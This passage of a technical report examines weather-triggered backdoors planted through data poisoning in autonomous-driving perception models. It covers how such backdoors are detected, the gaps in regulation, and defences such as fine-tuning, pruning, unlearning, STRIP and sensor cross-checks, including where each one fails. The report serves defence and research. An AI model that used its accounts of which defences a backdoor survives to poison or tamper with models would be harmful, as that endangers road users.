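Such a large difference takes few images to detect. With ten independent rainy scenes, the backdoored model would almost certainly miss at least five pedestrians, while the reference model would do so only about 0.4% of the time. The scenes must be separate because ten consecutive frames of one street are nearly the same test repeated. A backdoor with a lower success rate would take more scenes to detect.

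The comparison is cleanest when only the weather changes. A tester can hose down a closed road in front of a parked camera, use a rain facility to add falling drops, or use software to add rain to a dry recording. Each method leaves out part of a real storm. A backdoor triggered by a grey sky, for example, would not activate under a sprinkler on a sunny day. Testing with software rain could miss a backdoor that responds only to real photographs, and would miss one like the sunset attack, which depends on a particular image generator, unless the tester used the same generator.

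Testing with several kinds of rain reduces this risk, and one of them should be real rainy footage, even though it cannot match the dry scenes exactly. Testing in snow or glare might also reveal a rain backdoor, because Berta and colleagues found that many of their backdoored models tended to assign unfamiliar images to the poisoned class, not only the images the attacker had chosen.

### How faithful simulated rain is

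Rain facilities let a tester repeat the same scene as often as necessary, but the setting on the control panel is an unreliable guide to the rain. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from two European facilities:

| Facility | Setting (mm per hour) | Measured average (mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 25 | 17.4 |
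| CARISSMA, outdoor | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN, indoor | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN, indoor | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN, indoor | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN, indoor | 175 | 139 |

At a setting of 50, one facility therefore produced about 38% less rain than intended and the other 22% less.

Xia and colleagues also measured the rain at 45 points beneath three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. At the "drizzle" setting, average rainfall along six parallel paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour, so two cars driving through the same test half a metre apart could be exposed to quite different rain.

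The simulated drops were also unrealistic. Too many were small and slow, possibly because the nozzles broke the water into a fine spray. Xia and colleagues compared the drops' sizes and speeds with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of real rain collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. The two paths they recommend for testing scored 0.43 and 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match. The real samples reached only 20 mm per hour, so they cannot be used to judge how realistic a facility's heaviest settings are.

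A change in the test equipment can also be mistaken for a change in the sensor. In an earlier experiment that Xia and colleagues review, a LiDAR recorded fewer points on its target as the artificial rain got heavier, but the number rose again at 120 mm per hour. The researchers attributed this rise to a different nozzle arrangement, which changed the drops and their distribution.

These errors matter less in a paired test because both models analyse the same recordings. If the spray is heavier than intended, the reference model will also perform worse. Unrealistic rain is therefore more likely to make the test miss a backdoor than to make it flag a clean model. Xia and colleagues checked their paths against LiDAR readings rather than camera images, which depend more on lighting and exposure. A path that suits a LiDAR test may still lack the features a backdoored camera model has learned to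 recognise.

### Combined conditions

A trigger that requires several conditions at once is much harder to find by chance. Suppose the backdoor activates only in rain, at night and near roadworks, a combination found in 0.05% of frames. A test set of 10,000 frames would include about five of these. If the backdoor again raises the miss rate in them from 12% to 90%, it causes about four extra misses and raises the overall miss rate by 0.04 percentage points. Separate scores for rain or for night would also change very little.

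Random testing is inefficient here. The number of frames $n$ needed for a 95% chance of including at least one with the full combination satisfies

$$1-(1-0.0005)^n = 0.95,$$

which gives about 5,990. One frame would prove nothing, because an honest model also misses 12% of pedestrians in these conditions. Collecting ten would take about 20,000 random frames on average, and far more if the ten had to come from separate scenes.

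Choosing the scenes deliberately greatly reduces the number needed. A list of 12 conditions, such as rain, darkness, low sun and roadworks, gives 66 pairs and 220 combinations of three. Testing each in ten scenes takes 660 scenes for the pairs and 2,200 for the combinations of three, and fewer in practice because some combinations, such as darkness and low sun, cannot occur. If a car switches networks with the weather, as in the VillainNet scenario, each network it can select needs the same tests.

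A model without a backdoor will occasionally fail a test by chance. If it has a 0.4% chance of failing each of 286 tests, it will fail about one of them on average. Repeating the failed test with ten new scenes should show whether the failure was due to chance, since a second chance failure would be very unlikely. A harder problem is that the tests cover only the 12 conditions somebody thought to include, so an attacker who learned which ones they were could choose a different condition as the trigger.

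## Removing the backdoor and limiting its effect

No test covers every condition, so a developer also needs defences that work when nobody has identified the trigger. Some apply before training, some repair the trained model, and others act while the car is driving. The experiments closest to weather used mud, reflections and colour changes. Several repair methods have been tested only on patches and other digital patterns.

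### Checking who supplied the data

A developer can record where each image came from and who labelled it, and store a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If a model's original developer publishes a hash of the weights, a buyer can likewise detect later edits, such as those made by the AI agents in *TrojanMaxxing*. A matching hash doesn't show that the labels were right or that the original model had no backdoor. The records become more useful once the model fails in rain, because the developer can check who labelled the suspect frames and find every other frame that person labelled.

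A more direct defence is to have two companies label the bad-weather images independently. In nuScenes, about 7,800 of 40,000 frames would need labelling twice, or only about 900 if the developer worried mainly about rain at night. If each company accidentally missed 5% of pedestrians in the rain, they would disagree on about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the roughly 54,000 cases, and a third annotator would have to settle about 5,100. If someone at one company deleted every pedestrian label, the disagreement would rise to 95%.

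### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the cybersecurity requirements for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers must manage risks from suppliers and assess a long list of threats, plus "any other relevant risk". One listed threat is hardware or software engineered to enable an attack, which arguably covers a backdoored model. But most of the list concerns servers, communications, software updates and access to the vehicle's data. The regulation doesn't mention training data or machine learning, so an authority could probably approve a car without checking who labelled the rainy images used to train its perception system.

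The regulation may help more after a fault appears. Manufacturers must keep monitoring cars on the road, report the results at least once a year, and equip vehicles to provide forensic data about attacks. To trace a weather backdoor, investigators would need to know the weather and the model version at the time of each error, but the regulation doesn't require either.

Industry standards leave a similar gap. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* notes that Regulation 155 maps closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers datasets, but mainly as a source of unintended failures. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists the work on Regulation 155 that a UN group reported in September 2026. The list includes vehicles built in several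 stages and separate approval of components, but not training data.

The EU's AI Act names poisoning and, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against manipulation of training data and pre-trained components. Article 15 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

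However, Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's driving system. Vehicle approval law is in Section B of Annex I, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that only a few other articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI in products covered by that section. Some of those articles require the Commission to take requirements such as Article 15's into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A legal duty to guard against poisoned driving data could therefore still come through those rules, but it would take longer.

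### Retraining on trusted data

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data that the developer trusts. It works best if that data contradicts the backdoor. Consider a neuron that helps to erase pedestrians in the rain and is silent in dry scenes. Let $a(x)$ be its activity on image $x$, and $w$ the weight that connects it to a neuron in the next layer. Training changes $w$ in proportion to

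$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = a(x)\,\delta(x),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error and $\delta(x)$ is how much that error would change if the next neuron received slightly more input. In a dry scene $a(x) = 0$, so the error gives no reason to change $w$, however long the training lasts. A thousand perfectly labelled dry streets would leave this part of the backdoor intact.

In real networks, many neurons respond to both rain and other things, so training on dry scenes changes them somewhat. Developers also commonly use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step and gradually weakens connections that don't help the network fit the trusted data.

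Fine-tuning on clean data only slowly weakened the mud backdoor in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. The backdoor made a LaneATT model shift lane markings sideways when mud appeared in the image, with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 94%. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR by 3.45% after 25 passes through the data and by 7.41% after 50. A model without a backdoor would probably still score about 53% on this measure, so even the longer run removed less than a fifth of the backdoor's effect. The clean images probably contained little or no mud, which would explain why the backdoor survived.

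A developer who suspects that rain is the trigger therefore needs trusted images that show the affected objects in rain. A set of 2,000 trusted frames would include about 12 rainy ones if it had the same share of rain as the Waymo dataset, and about 390 if it had the same share as nuScenes. Only about 45 of those 390 would show rain at night. Twelve rainy frames would probably be too few, because a broad trigger can survive some examples that contradict it, as Wen and colleagues found with a trigger based on text length.

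If the records identify a suspect supplier, the developer can instead remove all of that supplier's data and train a new model from scratch. This is more thorough, but it requires a full training run and may leave little bad-weather data in the dataset.

### Removing suspicious neurons

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, because some of them may exist only to respond to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest. In the mud experiment, the researchers tested the pruning step on the last convolutional layer, which has 512 neurons:

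| Neurons removed | Lane points correct on clean images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 75 | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 79.3% | 83.9% |
| 125 | 30.1% | 62.4% |
| 150 | 8.1% | 33.0% |
| 200 | 0% | 7.0% |

Pruning ruined the lane model well before it removed the backdoor. Jiang got a similar result with the uniform colour shift. He pruned classifiers until their accuracy had fallen by more than 8%, and the attack success rate stayed above the accuracy throughout.

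If all the clean images were taken in dry weather, the neurons inactive on them include some that a model without a backdoor needs in the rain, so pruning might remove a rain backdoor but also make the model worse in rain. If the clean images include rain, those neurons are active and pruning will tend to keep them, including any that belong to the backdoor.

### Unlearning a trigger and leaving others

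A developer who knows the trigger can add it to images, label them correctly and train the model on them. Researchers call this unlearning. If the trigger is rain, this means fine-tuning on correctly labelled rainy scenes.

But a model that no longer responds to one trigger may still respond to others. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested this with a search for new triggers. They first averaged the model's internal features over clean images and over the same images with the original trigger. The difference gives a direction in which the trigger moves the features:

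$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

For each clean image, they then looked for small pixel changes that made the attacker's class more likely and also moved the features along $d$. The resulting image $x'$ maximises

$$-\ell\big(M(x'),y_t\big) + \beta\,\varphi(x')\cdot d,$$

where $\varphi(x')$ stands for the features and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second aim.

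They ran the search after two published repairs. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, and neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes it to concentrate on the same parts of an image as a clean model. The figures are ASRs for one type of classifier on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give about 10%:

| Original trigger | After BAN: original | After BAN: new triggers | After NAD: original | After NAD: new triggers |
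|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warped image | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Pattern made for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A developer who tested only the original trigger would have concluded that both repairs worked. Direct unlearning had a similar result. The original trigger's success rate usually fell to about chance, but new triggers often still worked. Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning the new triggers, but for three of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, another search for triggers still succeeded on at least 95% of images.

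These figures may overstate how much of the backdoor survived. Small, carefully chosen pixel changes can fool clean models too, and Abad and colleagues don't report running the same search on one. On backdoored models, an ordinary search that ignored $d$ often worked about as well. Some of the new triggers could therefore be evasion attacks that have little to do with the backdoor.

The study did not test weather, and rain would not produce a pattern computed for one particular image. For a rain backdoor, the greater risk is a natural condition that resembles the trigger. In an experiment with the white-square trigger, Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean images towards those of triggered ones. At 60% of the distance, the average probability of the attacker's class had risen from about 7% to about 90%. If a rain backdoor behaved similarly, a partial resemblance would often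 be enough to activate it. A developer who has unlearned synthetic rain should therefore retest the model with real rain, wet roads, spray and low contrast.

### Altering the image first

A system can also alter each image before the model analyses it, in the hope of destroying the trigger. Jiang tested three such defences on CIFAR-10. DeepSweep fine-tunes the model on altered images and then alters the test images too, ShrinkPad makes each image slightly smaller and fills the gap with black pixels, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. The table gives the ASR:

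| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (BadNets) | 100.0% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Blended picture | 96.0% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| Reflection (Refool) | 92.5% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 44.6% |
| Photo filter | 99.1% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Uniform colour shift | 97.6% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

The paper's introduction says that common transformations easily disable natural-style triggers such as reflections, photo filters and weather. The results support this only for compression, since reflections and filters mostly survived the other two defences. The paper did not test the weather trigger, the sunset attack by Cheng and colleagues, because that attack requires control of the training process.

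Compression also lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 to 9 percentage points, a large loss for a driving system. However, the images were only 32 pixels square. Compression at the same setting would probably damage a camera's larger images less, though it might also damage the trigger less.

Of these triggers, the blended picture is the most similar to the rain overlay in the crowd-counting attack, and shrinking the image disabled it most of the time. This is probably because the picture always had the same size and position in training, so even a small change put it out of place. An attacker's rain overlay might fail for the same reason. Real rain may be harder to disable because it has no fixed position, and a wet street still looks wet in a compressed photograph.

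Jiang also tried shifting the colours of each test image at random. This defence worked only when the random shift happened to cancel out the attacker's. Otherwise it had little effect or even helped the attack. A defender who suspects a particular trigger can do better by trying to reverse it, using a rain-removal network if the trigger is rain.

### Rain removal as a defence

A rain-removal network could disable a backdoor that responds to streaks in the air or drops on the lens. It would probably not remove the dark, shiny road, the reflected headlights or the grey sky, so a backdoor that had learned any of those cues would still activate. There appears to be no published test of rain removal against a rain backdoor. A simple test would be to apply the network to rainy images and measure how far the ASR falls, then run a clean model on the processed images to check whether the processing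 harms ordinary detection.

The extra network takes time on every frame, can erase real detail or add false detail in heavy rain, and could itself be poisoned by an attacker, as Ding and colleagues showed. A developer would therefore have to check its training data as carefully as the detector's.

*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* suggests removing reflections from the image, raising an alarm when the model writes an unusually long answer, or training the model on harmless reflections paired with normal answers, but it tests none of these defences. Training on harmless reflections is the most promising because it directly contradicts what the backdoor taught the model, as training on correctly labelled rain would for a rain trigger. The alarm would catch a long preamble regardless of the trigger, but it would also flag legitimate long answers,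 which a complicated scene in bad weather might well produce.

### STRIP and blended images

STRIP looks for triggers while the model is in use. It blends the incoming image with several clean ones and runs the model on each blend. A stop sign blended with other signs should produce uncertain, varying answers. If it carries a strong trigger, the model may keep answering "speed limit" with confidence. With $N$ blends, and $p_{n,c}$ as the probability that the model gives class $c$ for blend $n$, STRIP calculates the average entropy

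$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}.$$

If the model assigns 50% probability to each of two classes on every blend, $H$ is 1 bit. If it assigns 99% to one class and 1% to another, $H$ is about 0.08 bits, and such a low value suggests a trigger.

STRIP assumes that the trigger survives blending. A yellow square often does, but blending diluted Jiang's colour shift so much that the model's answers varied as much for triggered images as for clean ones, and STRIP couldn't tell them apart. Rain would probably be diluted too. If a wet patch of road with a brightness of 80 is blended with a dry patch with a brightness of 120, the result is 100, which halves the darkening. Blending with other rainy images would preserve more of the rain, but it would also add rain to dry images, which might then activate the backdoor.

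STRIP also needs a model that gives one answer per image, so it does not suit a detector whose backdoor makes it miss a single pedestrian. And it is slow. If each run takes 20 milliseconds, running ten blended images one after another adds 200 milliseconds. With that much delay, the driving networks in one of the earlier studies failed on almost every route.

### Comparing sensors and models

A car can compare its camera detections with those of a separate LiDAR or radar detector. UNECE suggests a similar measure against manipulated sensor data, in which manufacturers correlate information from different sources. The detectors should work separately, because *BadFusion* showed that a trigger in the camera image alone can corrupt a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data.

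Honest sensors also disagree more in bad weather. The following figures are illustrative and assume that the two detectors make their errors independently:

| | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | They disagree | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, no backdoor | 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| Rain, no backdoor | 12% | 10% | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| Rain, backdoor in the camera model | 90% | 10% | 82% | 9% |

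If the car brakes whenever either detector reports a pedestrian, the backdoor hides 9% of pedestrians instead of 90%. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because both sensors tend to miss people who are far away or partly hidden. The car would also brake for every false detection by either sensor, and in rain, spray from other vehicles could cause more false detections.

A single disagreement is weak evidence of an attack, since detectors without a backdoor disagree about one pedestrian in five in this example. A manufacturer can learn much more from the disagreement rate across a fleet. If it normally sees 20% disagreement in rain and finds 82% after a software update, it has good reason to withdraw the update.

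LiDAR and radar may confirm that there is a sign at the roadside but usually cannot tell whether it reads "stop". A second camera model can check this, provided that it shares neither a label supplier nor a pre-trained component with the first. Running a second model of the same size roughly doubles the computation. If the car stops whenever the two models disagree, some of those stops will be unnecessary and, on a fast, wet road, dangerous.

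### Slowing down outside the tested range

The last defence limits what the car does when it cannot rely on its perception. A developer can define the range of conditions in which the system has passed its tests and make the car slow down, hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe outside that range. Article 15 of the AI Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans of this general kind as a way to make systems robust, though not as a direct requirement for cars.

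The range has to include combinations of conditions. If testers have tried rain and darkness only separately, a rainy night is outside the range. The decision should also be based on a rain sensor, a light sensor or a weather service, because a backdoored camera model might misjudge the conditions as well as the pedestrians.

Slowing down gives another sensor or a human driver more time to correct an error. A car that starts to brake after half a second on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs about 27 metres to stop from 50 km/h but about 11 metres from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, the car can still stop in time if its radar first detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead. If every detector has learned to ignore pedestrians in the rain, slowing down makes a collision less severe but does not prevent it.

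This caution also reduces service in bad weather that doesn't trigger a backdoor. In a city where it rains 10% of the time, a taxi fleet that stopped for all rain would lose about a tenth of its service. If the tests covered everything except violent rain, which fell 0.5% of the time, the loss would be one-twentieth as large. Fewer stops would therefore offset part of the cost of more testing in bad weather.

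The rule also works only if the car can measure the condition. A rain sensor would not detect mud on the road or a reflection in the windscreen, so the car would continue at its normal speed.
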